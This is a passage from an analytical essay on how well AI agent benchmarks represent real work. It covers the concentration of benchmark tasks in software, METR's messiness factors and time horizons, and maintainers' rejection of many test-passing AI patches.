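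Critics also object that O\*NET lags behind new work. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper from Anthropic's index, calls the database static and notes that it cannot capture tasks that AI creates. Lund and colleagues point out that O\*NET has no separate category for data workers, the people who prepare and label training data, often outside the United States. O\*NET's administrators do revise the database. They updated some information on all 923 main occupations every year from 2022 to 2025 and have added tasks involving drones to 55 occupations. New information from workers and experts arrives more slowly. Release 30.1 updated only 78 occupations from those sources, according to O\*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*.

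The task list's age may matter less than its omission of how tasks are ordered and coordinated. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) scored how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, using both the November 2021 list and a later one. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.998, so revisions since 2021 have hardly changed how occupations compare. This comparison cannot detect new kinds of work that neither list includes.

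### Which fields a benchmark should cover

Wang and colleagues and GDPval both start from the existing labour market. The best argument for this is that evaluators who pick fields because agents do well there, or because a program can check the answers, get results that reflect those choices. Wang and colleagues avoid this by defining their categories purely from human occupations. Their approach also reveals neglected fields, such as management and law, where they classify 88% and 70% of the work as digital but find few benchmark tasks.

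Patwardhan and colleagues also argue that tests across today's occupations can show which work AI might affect before companies have adopted it. Adoption figures lag behind what a technology can do, because technologies such as electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) launch a benchmark from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells analysis to investors. They call it a mistake to build a general benchmark on GDP shares or O\*NET, and they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from sectors that can earn a high return on the best models. GDPx therefore covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. In a later post, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) say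 that Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model, is already not worth its price for many tasks.

This is a good argument if the purpose is to compare the best models. If a cheap model can already write most letters to tenants, adding more of these letters to a benchmark will not help a buyer decide whether to pay for an expensive model. The real estate figures also support the objection to using GDP shares. A designer who gave real estate 13.8% of a benchmark to match its share of GDP would be weighting office tasks by the rent on buildings.

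The revenue claim is a forecast, and SemiAnalysis sells analysis to people who invest on such forecasts. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, since it sells some of the models that GDPval tests. Anthropic's data give the revenue claim limited support. Conversations about better-paid work use more tokens on average, but those about pharmacists' tasks use about a twentieth as many as those about statistical assistants' tasks, even though pharmacists earn nearly three times as much. Choosing fields by where better models will matter also requires a prediction, which may miss a field that later becomes important.

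The right approach depends on the question. An estimate of how much of today's work agents can do has to include government and insurance, even if a cheap model is good enough for the work in those sectors. A chip company choosing between two expensive models will learn little from an average score that includes concierges' tasks.

### Why automation changes the value of a task

Wages and prices measure what work is worth under current conditions, and automation changes those conditions. Suppose companies buy 1,000 market reports a year from human analysts at $100 each. Agents then learn to write equally good reports for $2, and the companies order 5,000. Spending on reports falls from $100,000 to $10,000. The companies save $98,000 on the reports they would have bought anyway and get some further benefit from the extra 4,000. Weighting reports by spending would give them ten times as much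 weight before automation as after, and neither spending total measures how much the buyers benefit.

When agents do part of a job, the work they cannot do limits output. Suppose a consultant spends six hours on analysis and two hours with the client for each project. An agent that can do all the analysis but none of the client work has a success rate of 75%, weighted by hours. If the analysis no longer takes any of the consultant's time, they can complete four projects in the time one used to take. If they need two hours to check the analysis, they can complete only two. If there are no more clients, output does not rise at all. The weighted success rate is 75% in all three cases, so it cannot be used to forecast output.

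*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Code per person and sales per representative rose, but human attention came to limit what the agents could contribute. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

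Automating one task can also make the remaining human work more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which the quality of the result is the product of the qualities of the tasks, so one poorly done task lowers the value of all the others. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Suppose a job has two tasks, and each hour a worker spends on a task adds one-eighth to its quality. A worker who splits an eight-hour day equally produces a result of quality 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a machine does one task with a quality of only 0.4, the worker can spend all eight hours on the other and raise its quality to 1, so the result is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. That is 60% better, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. A benchmark that compared the two on that task alone would count the machine's work as a failure.

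Gans and Goldfarb conclude that partial automation can raise workers' income, and that indices which add up the risk to each task overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other. But people may not keep the valuable part of the work forever. In the model of *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), tasks that are already automated make up a smaller share of the economy as machines become more productive, a form of the Baumol effect. When tasks complement each other, however, the automation of more tasks outweighs this effect, and capital owners' share of income grows.

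Companies can also change the tasks themselves. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who often said the most valuable uses involved reorganising roles and workplaces. A benchmark of existing tasks would not include these new arrangements. Reorganisation can also make the gains from better agents uneven. In Demirer and colleagues' model, a somewhat better agent may change little while a company divides work the same way. Once the agent is reliable enough to run several steps without a check, the company may hand over the whole sequence at once.

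## Why benchmark tasks cluster in software and research

Computing and mathematics employ 7.6% of US workers but make up about 45% of the benchmark content that Wang and colleagues examined. They compared 72,342 tasks from 43 agent benchmarks with the work of 1,016 US occupations. They included benchmarks in which agents act step by step in an interactive environment, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work.

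GPT-5 matched each task's instructions to all the O\*NET job families and work activities that applied. A task to review how a company has categorised its expenses, for example, fits both finance and office support. Many large benchmarks consist of very similar tasks, so the researchers sampled them in small batches until further batches added hardly any new kinds of work. Most large benchmarks supplied 300 tasks each, and the whole sample contained 10,288.

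### Where the tasks are

Computing and mathematics account for 8,622 of the 19,179 examples, or about 45%, according to The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*, which describes the study's charts. Management accounts for 1.4%, architecture and engineering for 0.7% and law for 0.3%. Yet Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management, 71% of architecture and engineering and 70% of law as digital.

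Two of O\*NET's 41 work activities, "getting information" and "working with computers", dominate the benchmarks. The benchmarks include 6,840 examples of working with computers but none of guiding subordinates or developing teams. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) similarly lists social reasoning and emotional intelligence among the abilities that current AI benchmarks largely do not measure.

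The two dominant activities represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment, weighted by how important each activity is to each job. Wang and colleagues stress how small these shares are, but if all 41 shares add up to 100%, the average is also only 2.4%. The imbalance comes from how many benchmark tasks the two activities get.

The benchmarks look broader if we count every kind of work they test, however little. WorkArena and OfficeBench, both in the table, test office tasks, and Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line.

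| Benchmark | Tasks | Tasks sampled | Job families touched (of 23) | Activities touched (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 300 | 3 | 7 |
| Terminal-Bench | 232 | 232 | 9 | 12 |
| WorkArena | 16,833 | 300 | 6 | 9 |
| OfficeBench | 300 | 300 | 9 | 18 |
| GDPval | 220 | 220 | 11 | 24 |
| All 43 | 72,342 | 10,288 | 13 | 35 |

A job family counts as covered if it has even one task, so this coverage can be very thin. The tasks outside computing, business and office work also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of small steps in the agent's work, and found few tasks in these other fields with more than six steps.

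### How far to trust the count

The researchers compared GPT-5's choices with those of two human annotators on a sample of 90 tasks. The annotators and the model agreed 90.9% of the time on fields and 89.3% on activities. According to an appendix, three graduate students also graded the model's answers for 20 tasks from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% and 93%. Grading the answers instead of sorting the tasks from scratch probably raised the agreement. Some tasks have no single right answer. Building a music recommendation system, for instance, could belong to media or to computing.

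Errors on this scale can't explain a share of 45%, but they can distort the counts for the smallest fields. If GPT-5 overlooked law in 1% of the sampled tasks, the true number of legal examples would be about 160 instead of 60. Law would still be rare, but the figure of 0.3% is much less certain than the overall imbalance.

The 45% is a share of 19,179 examples, which come from only 10,288 sampled tasks, apparently because a task counts once for every field it fits. If so, 8,622 of the tasks, or 84%, relate to computing. The eight benchmarks that the study groups under software engineering supplied only 2,572 tasks, so most of the computing tasks would have to come from other areas, such as web browsing and scientific data analysis. GPT-5 may have assigned some of them to computing simply because the agent uses a computer.

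A count of tasks does not measure how much attention a benchmark gets. SWE-bench and CRMArena, a benchmark of customer-management work, each contribute 300 tasks, although Kwa and colleagues call SWE-bench Verified an industry standard. Using each benchmark's full size would be no better, because three of them (ColBench, WorkArena and the shopping benchmark WebShop) contain 68% of all the tasks. METR's suite, the basis of the time-horizon measurements, is not among the 43 benchmarks. Weighting benchmarks by their influence would probably make the concentration in software and research look greater.

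The comparison with total employment exaggerates the gap, however, because total employment includes physical work that software agents are not expected to do. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) used language models to rate the tasks in O\*NET, and the main model rated 43.9% of them as needing a human body. If the same share of employment is physical, and all computing work is digital, then computing makes up about 14% of digital employment, which is still less than a third of its share of the benchmark examples.

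The digital shares for individual fields may be too high. Wang and colleagues had a language model label every O\*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option. Calming an angry employee doesn't fit either label well, so some of management's 88% may be work that an agent can't do through a screen.

A task can be relevant to an occupation without being typical of it. Looking up a statute is relevant to law, but a benchmark full of such searches would be a poor measure of how well an agent advises clients. Wang and colleagues make this distinction and report that 27% of the tasks involve only one activity. They add on their project page, *AI Agents for Human Work*, that some tasks resemble real work only on the surface.

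### Where the skew comes from

Wang and colleagues attribute the clustering to "methodological convenience": designers prefer fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. They inferred this from the pattern of tasks and did not test it against other explanations. At least five causes are plausible, and they reinforce one another.

**Automatic grading.** Building graders for SWE-bench took little extra work because programmers had already written tests for each fix. Most tasks collected from real use come without a verifier, a program that checks the result, and *Veritas* (2026) describes writing one as slow and expensive. This is partly because the task text often omits some requirements. For example, company policy may require an agent to ask for confirmation before refunding a customer and to report back afterwards.

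Tasks that involve ordinary desktop software need instructions, starting files and checks that match one another. *UI-Mate* (2026), which automates the construction of such tasks, requires that the checker reject the starting state and accept a correctly finished one. A checker that meets this requirement can still miss important flaws in the work. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering software, criticises general computer-use benchmarks because their checks rarely examine the engineering properties of what the agent makes. Confirming that a bracket will hold its load is much harder than confirming that a drawing of it exists in the right format.

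Benchmarks can cover work other than coding despite these obstacles. *Gym-Anything* (2026) chooses software by its contribution to GDP and has checkable tasks for all 22 major occupation groups. An AI model grades the results using a checklist and answers taken from the scripts that set up each task, so nobody has to write a separate grading program.

A merged pull request in a public repository gives a benchmark designer a problem, the files needed to work on it and a solution that experts accepted, often with tests. Millions of them are free to download, so many that SWE-bench could discard more than 97% of those it collected. By contrast, a law firm's drafts and a manager's staffing decisions are mostly confidential, and nobody stores them together with a record of whether they turned out well.

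Most people who build agent benchmarks are computer scientists, and they tend to choose tasks from work they know. According to *TheAgentCompany* (2024), some earlier teams chose tasks from their own members' computer activity, which biased the benchmarks toward what matters to computer-science academics. *TheAgentCompany* instead started with O\*NET and looked for occupations that employ many people. Choosing familiar tasks also saves money, since a programmer can tell whether a bug report makes sense but would have to hire a lawyer to judge a contract.

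Commercial demand is one reason benchmark tasks cluster in software. The Decoder reports that software development accounts for nearly half of the tool calls that agents make through Anthropic's public API, while other industries account for a few percent each. Companies that sell coding agents want to know which model codes best. Benchmarks also contribute to this demand, since customers buy coding agents partly because developers have spent years improving them on coding benchmarks.

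Some evaluators chose software and machine-learning tasks because they want to know when AI could speed up its own development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that many companies' safety frameworks address this possibility. Anthropic's, for example, has a threshold based on compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. RE-Bench tests related skills, and so does PaperBench, in which agents try to replicate machine-learning papers. Benchmarks used for this purpose don't need to cover other kinds of work, such as accounting.

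Automatic grading alone can't explain why software has so many more benchmark tasks than other work that is easy to check. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink scored occupations from 0 to 100 by how feasible it is to train AI on their tasks, taking into account how easily the results can be checked. Computing and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, but office and administrative support was close behind at 53.2. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks scored highest, all above 75. The scores are language models' judgements, but three different models gave very similar rankings. If ease of checking were the deciding factor, one would expect many payroll benchmarks. Public data, familiarity and demand probably explain much of the remaining difference.

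### The selection argument

A skewed benchmark could still give the right rate of progress if agents were improving equally fast at everything. There is a well-known argument that they are not:

1. Verifiable tasks, whose results a program can check quickly and cheaply, are easier to build benchmarks from.
2. They are also easier to train on by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward.
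3. Models have therefore improved most on verifiable tasks.
4. So benchmarks oversample the tasks on which models have improved most, and their scores rise faster than agents' ability at work in general.

The distortion would be like the one in the earlier example, where agent B improved only on clean tasks. Its benchmark score rose by nine points, but its success rate at the company rose by three.

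The cost of writing verifiers is good evidence that verifiable tasks are easier to turn into benchmarks. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay that helped popularise this argument, goes further and asserts that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have answers that are objective and quick to check. The advantage of verifiable tasks is shrinking as AI models learn to grade work and write verifiers, though the verifiers are still imperfect. Those tested in *Veritas* erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions.

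A program that grades a benchmark can also supply the reward for training. The same essay proposes a "verifier's law", which states that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Its main evidence is that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved them. But a sample of almost entirely verifiable tasks can't show that progress on other tasks was slower.

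Experiments that compare the two kinds of task provide better evidence. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models with either a verifier or a reward model, a second AI model that scores answers for quality. On AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended requests, the models trained with a verifier scored 29.9 after training on mathematics questions and 35.1 after training on questions from the web. Another model, trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions, scored only 30.3. Training with the reward model on chat requests produced a score of 61.2. Training on verifiable questions therefore did little to improve answers to open-ended requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the more general point that verifiable rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality.

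The same results show that developers can train models on open-ended tasks by other means. *J-Zero* (2026) compares two methods by which small models generate their own training tasks. The older one, R-Zero, treats the most common answer among a model's attempts as correct, which makes no sense for an essay. In models of two sizes, it raised scores by 4.7 and 4.3 points on verifiable tasks but by only 3.1 and 2.3 on open-ended ones. J-Zero, which adds a judge, raised scores slightly more on open-ended tasks (11.2 and 10.2 points) than on verifiable ones (9.5 and 7.9). Since AI models also grade tests such as AlpacaEval, some of the gain may come from learning what AI judges rate highly. Still, the disadvantage of open-ended tasks seems to depend on the training method and may not last.

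The least settled part of the argument is whether models have improved most on verifiable tasks. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They point out that expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced in their first tests. This shows a weakness in open-ended research, but one round of tests can't establish that the gap is growing.

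*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that newer language models improved by similar amounts in most job families. The study gave 41 models tasks based on more than 6,000 O\*NET entries and asked experienced workers whether a manager would accept the answers without edits. Across all models, the success rate was 55.6% in computing and mathematics, 56.0% in management and 49.8% in law. Experienced workers, not a program, judged the answers, so the study is direct evidence that models have improved at work that is hard to check automatically.

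The study is weaker evidence about agents. Each prompt contained all the information needed for the task, and the models had to answer in at most 700 words. They did not have to open files, use software or deal with other people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study compares job families, each of which contains both verifiable and open-ended tasks. Written answers may have improved evenly across fields while agents have advanced fastest where they could be trained against a verifier.

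Kwa and colleagues note that benchmark designers also often pick tasks that are hard for current models, which makes AI look worse compared with people. A new benchmark may therefore understate what agents can do at first, then exaggerate their progress as developers train on similar tasks.

### In defence of the skew

The main defence of testing so much code is that programming is useful far beyond the software industry. An accountant can use a script to reconcile two ledgers, and a biologist can use one to analyse measurements. An agent that writes good code can do these tasks too, and can operate many programs without clicking through menus. Wang and colleagues accept that better software skills could speed up work in many fields. Their coverage figures give this some support, since Terminal-Bench touches nine job families, as many as OfficeBench.

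An agent may write a flawless script to reconcile ledgers and still treat a disputed invoice as settled. Wang and colleagues object that general software benchmarks miss much of what is specific to other fields. The usefulness of code is a good reason to test coding heavily, but testing whether a coding score predicts success in accounting requires accounting tasks.

Current usage also helps justify the focus on software. If nearly half of agents' tool calls serve software development, a benchmark that is half software reflects what customers now use agents for. It can help them choose a product, and developers can use it to find faults that affect many people. This justification is weaker for forecasts about the wider economy, because such a benchmark has the fewest tasks from fields where people rarely use agents today.

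## How benchmark tasks differ from everyday software work

A benchmark of only software tasks can still be a poor sample of software work. SWE-bench, for example, covers only bug fixes and feature requests. Google engineer Satish Chandra points out in *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering* (Communications of the ACM) that code review, debugging and code transformation have no widely used benchmarks. Even a benchmark task that looks like an ordinary bug fix usually has fewer complications, requires less knowledge of the project and has to meet a lower standard than the same job at work.

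### Messiness

Kwa and colleagues list five ways in which METR's tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every result, the agent works alone, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, a single mistake seldom ruins the attempt, and the environment stays the same unless the agent changes it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* cites this list to argue that people read too much into METR's time horizons.

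To measure the effect of such differences, METR drew up 16 "messiness" factors that it thought were typical of real work and likely to affect agents.

| Factor | A task has it if |
|---|---|
| Real-life source | It comes from or represents a complete real task that nobody has simplified |
| Limited resource | Success depends on using something irreplaceable wisely, such as a fixed number of guesses |
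| Not easily resettable | The agent can't easily return to the starting state |
| Irreversible mistakes | A weaker professional would have a more than 20% chance of permanently lowering their score in the first half of the task |
| Dynamic environment | Things change even if the agent does nothing |
| Difficult counterfactuals | The agent can't easily tell whether its own actions caused an effect |
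| Not purely automatic scoring | A person does some of the scoring |
| Implicit requirements | A result could meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and the scoring takes this into account |
| Unclear scoring | The agent doesn't know exactly what earns points, and this makes it harder to decide what to do |
| Exploited weaknesses | An opponent takes advantage of poor play |
| No means of checking | The task provides no way to check an answer along the way |
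| Real-time coordination | The agent has to coordinate with others or manage several processes at once |
| Self-modification | The agent has to change part of itself or build itself a tool |
| Self-improvement | The agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks |
| Information seeking | The agent has to find out things it could not have known beforehand |
| Novel situation | An unusual constraint or property causes much of the difficulty |

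Two contractors and a researcher labelled the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 factors, each worth one point. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate on a task by about 8 percentage points, relative to the rate expected from the task's length alone. An agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks of average messiness would be expected to succeed on about 34% of one-hour tasks that are two points messier and 66% of those that are two points cleaner. Messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation in success that length left unexplained.

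The agents' logs contain examples of these difficulties. Two of the tasks that were hardest relative to their length required the agent to work out a hidden function while limiting how often it probed the function. Agents often could not tell whether their answer was right because they lacked clear feedback. In another task, the instructions mentioned a manual for a programming interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the manual only after an error.

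The 8-point figure probably exaggerates the effect of messiness, because METR picked factors it expected to cause trouble for the models of the time. Kwa and colleagues expect the score to work less well for much older or newer models. The score also gives every factor the same weight, although many jobs carry a risk of irreversible mistakes and very few require self-improvement in METR's sense.

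Making a task messier can help an agent. METR took a task of finding a fact in a folder of reports, gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People then needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document was called "ARA report", and guessed. METR ran agents only about a hundred times across the two versions, so part of the increase may be chance.

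Agents improved about equally fast on cleaner and messier tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups, and Kwa and colleagues found no sign of a plateau on the messier tasks. This is some evidence that messiness lowers agents' success rates without slowing their improvement. But even in the messier group, no task scored above 8 points for messiness, and Kwa and colleagues do not rule out slower improvement on the work needed to automate a software engineer's job.

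We also cannot extend the 8-point rule to much messier work. A task that scores 12 is about nine points messier than the average, which would lower success by more than 70 percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 60% of average tasks would have a success rate below zero. The rule must fail at some point, and METR's suite has no tasks that would show where. The suite does not overlap with much messier software work, so reweighting the existing tasks cannot fix the problem.

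Messiness also affects the time horizon. The messier tasks in the 2025 suite tend to be longer, so part of the fall in success attributed to length in the fitted curve may be due to messiness. The larger 2026 suite has a similar weakness. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) says that its tasks vary in topic and messiness as well as length, so the horizon depends heavily on which types happen to be common at each length. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction.

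### Knowledge of the project

A maintainer who fixes a bug may remember similar bugs, know where to look in the code and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. METR designed its benchmark tasks to require little of this knowledge. To find out how much it matters, Kwa and colleagues took five recent issues from a METR repository and split one issue into two tasks. They compared how long maintainers and outside contractors took, and also gave the issues to three models. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would a pull request, from 0 if the solution needed a fundamental rewrite to 1 if they could merge it unchanged.

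| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score | o1's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A plotting step stops with a "file not found" error | 5 min | 81 min | 1 | 0.875 |
| A statistical procedure does not reweight its data | 20 min | 113 min | 0.25 | 0 |
| One half of the issue that METR split | 5 min | 69 min (slightly different version) | 1 | 0.85 |
| Ten Python files need simple comments | 5 min | 93 min | 0.75 | 0 |

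The contractors took about 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. They often did not know the tools or techniques in the code. The models had this knowledge but handled the wider context of the project poorly. On the task that needed only simple comments, none of the three models succeeded in about 30 attempts. Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well and maintainers' times did not, but the small number of tasks makes this weak evidence.

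A horizon based on newcomers' times therefore overstates what an agent can do relative to an experienced employee. Suppose an agent has a two-hour horizon. If an employee who knows the project is five times as fast as a newcomer, two-hour tasks take them 24 minutes, and if they are 18 times as fast, less than 7 minutes. A manager who read the horizon as two hours of that employee's work would overestimate it by a factor of five in the first case and 18 in the second.

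These ratios are probably too large for METR's benchmark, where prior knowledge matters less. METR's contractors are also probably more skilled than the average software engineer, which partly offsets their unfamiliarity with the project.

The ratio probably also depends on task length. In all four comparisons, the contractor needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainer, as if learning the project took a roughly fixed amount of time. If it always added 80 minutes, a newcomer would take 17 times as long as a maintainer on a five-minute job but only 1.2 times as long on an eight-hour job. METR's check of SWE-bench Verified fits this pattern. The benchmark includes estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who has spent a few hours with the code. Four tasks with estimates below 15 minutes took METR's contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, while two with estimates of one to four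 hours took them two to three hours.

The time needed to learn a project's context may not be fixed for longer projects, which can require knowledge that takes more than an afternoon to acquire. New software engineers often need weeks before they contribute much. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an agent with a one-month horizon might also learn on the job, which would make prior knowledge less important.

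The choice of reference group can change the trend in measured horizons as well as their level. Using the SWE-bench Verified estimates, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They attribute the difference to the estimates being far below contractors' times on the easiest tasks. Weak models succeed mostly on easy tasks, so the low estimates shorten their horizons and make later progress look faster. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes on SWE-bench Verified, whereas o1 had 39 and 51 minutes.

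People who know the project can also check an agent's work faster. Maintainers took an average of 3.5 minutes to grade a solution, and contractors took 8. If a maintainer could do a job in 5 minutes, a 3.5-minute check would use up most of the time saved, even if the solution were always right. However, easy jobs were usually quicker to check than the average.

### What counts as finished

Code can pass its tests without being ready to use. METR (2025) compared automatic scoring with holistic scoring, based on whether the work was usable as it stood. It gave 18 issues from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The issues had taken human maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent could not see the tests the maintainers had written for their own solutions.

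The agent passed those tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none could be merged without further work. The four that had passed the tests all lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of them had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, two had other code quality problems, and one did not implement the main function correctly.

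Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark, so 38% is about what one would expect for tasks of this length. The issues were therefore not unusually hard as programming problems, and the drop to zero came from the stricter standard. Reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original programmer spent on the whole job. The reviewers had not written the original code, and METR calls these estimates very rough.

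The zero acceptance rate is uncertain because it is based on only four test-passing patches. If the true rate were 50%, all four would still be rejected about 6% of the time. Both projects are also large and have strict rules on documentation, testing and style that many companies don't apply to internal tools.

A later METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), is larger and has more realistic reviewers. METR recruited four active maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 patches that five models, released between mid-2024 and late 2025, had written for 95 tasks. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, the most common fault that the August study found in patches.

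Maintainers are not perfectly consistent, so METR also showed them 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches were accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%. Even after this adjustment, roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests would not be merged. The models' test scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 35 points higher than their unadjusted rates.

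Some maintainers rejected patches because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others found that a patch broke code elsewhere or failed to fix the reported problem at all, despite passing the tests. The reasons for rejection varied between models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. The adjusted gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest and Sphinx each had only one reviewer, this variation could reflect the projects' standards or the reviewers' own.

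The change of standard has a large effect on time horizons:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude 4 Opus | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 50 min | 8 min |

METR considers the difference in level robust, but it considers the individual estimates unstable because most SWE-bench tasks are similar in length. The maintainers' column also appears to use unadjusted decisions, which makes 50% a demanding target because maintainers accept only 68% of human patches.

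Test scores may exaggerate how fast models are improving, as well as how capable they are now, but this study's evidence on the rate of improvement is inconclusive. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that were the best available when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

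METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where a valid patch had failed. Correcting for that error rate hardly changed METR's results. OpenAI's audit found far more faulty tests, but it examined only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently, where faulty tests are more likely.

### One score, one reference solution

Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that coding benchmarks measure the wrong thing. Companies use a model with a scaffold, a working environment, background documents and several kinds of feedback. A benchmark combines the effects of all of these into a single score, which people usually credit to the model. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 79.8% in a tool called ForgeCode, a difference of about 22 points, which is as large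 as the difference between some generations of models.

The scaffold's effect on scores varies. On METR's tasks, for example, commercial coding tools did no better than METR's scaffolds. Some teams on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard may also have tuned their tools to that benchmark, in which case scores would differ less between tools in everyday work. Either way, a company that uses a different scaffold from the benchmark's cannot assume it will get the published score.

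Gorinova and colleagues also object to judging work against one reference solution. SWE-bench's hidden tests can depend on the original programmer's choices, such as which functions exist and what inputs they take. OpenAI similarly points out that programmers write such tests to check a specific change, not to define a standard for every possible solution. Real assignments are often more open-ended, such as designing an interface or choosing between two ways of organising a program, and several answers could be good.

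Claude 2 passed the tests on the scikit-learn task described earlier with code quite unlike the maintainers', so this criticism goes too far if it suggests that SWE-bench rewards only imitation. A different design fails only if the tests depend on details of the original one. Such tests make the score too low, while tests that overlook clumsy or harmful code make it too high. Gorinova and colleagues cite a study in which 7.8% of the patches counted as correct failed other tests by the projects' developers and 29.6% behaved differently from the reference solution. Some of the patches that behaved differently may be valid alternatives. In METR's sample, undeserved passes were much more common than undeserved failures, at least by maintainers' standards.

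Their third complaint is that a single score doesn't show which part of a system failed. If an agent misses a requirement, the cause could be the model, a missing document or a weak automatic check, and finding out which may take many more runs.

They want benchmark operators to record the exact model, scaffold and environment, and to require at least one comparison in which something other than the model changes. They also propose replacing tests based on one solution with tests that accept any correct behaviour, and evaluating the parts of a system separately as well as together. Recording versions takes little effort, but they say that writing a grader that recognises good design without prescribing it is still an open problem. All six work at the company Tessl and have built an agent system of the kind they want benchmarks to evaluate, so they have a stake in the argument. The Terminal-Bench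 scores and METR's reviews independently support much of that argument.

### Clean tasks and second attempts

Clean benchmark tasks make failures easier to interpret. An agent that fails a task with clear instructions and a sound test probably lacks the ability to do it, whereas a failure that occurs because two managers wanted different things is weak evidence about the agent's programming. Clean tasks are also easy to repeat and give every model the same conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that SWE-bench Verified is realistic because models receive what a maintainer would see.

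The faulty tasks that OpenAI's audit found already make up about 16% of the benchmark, more than the 5 to 10% that Epoch AI had earlier estimated. Even if none of the tasks were flawed, a company would need other evidence to estimate how much of its programming an agent could take over.

METR also cautions against reading too much into the rejected patches, because human programmers usually revise their work after a review, while the agents had only one attempt and saw no comments. Many of the patches' faults, such as missing documentation or unusual formatting, look easy to correct once pointed out. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable patches, and thinks better prompting could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so current agents may do much better on the first attempt.

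How much time an agent's revisions save depends on how often they succeed and how long the reviews take. Suppose a maintainer would need 60 minutes to write a fix and 10 minutes to review one, and accepts half of an agent's first attempts. If the maintainer writes the fix after every rejection, the average time is 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 40 minutes. If the agent instead revises until the maintainer accepts its fix, and each revision also has a 50% chance of acceptance, the maintainer does two reviews on average, which take 20 minutes. But if each revision has only a 10% chance, the average rises to six reviews, or 60 minutes, which is as long as writing the fix without the agent.

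## How benchmark scores compare with results in real software and research work

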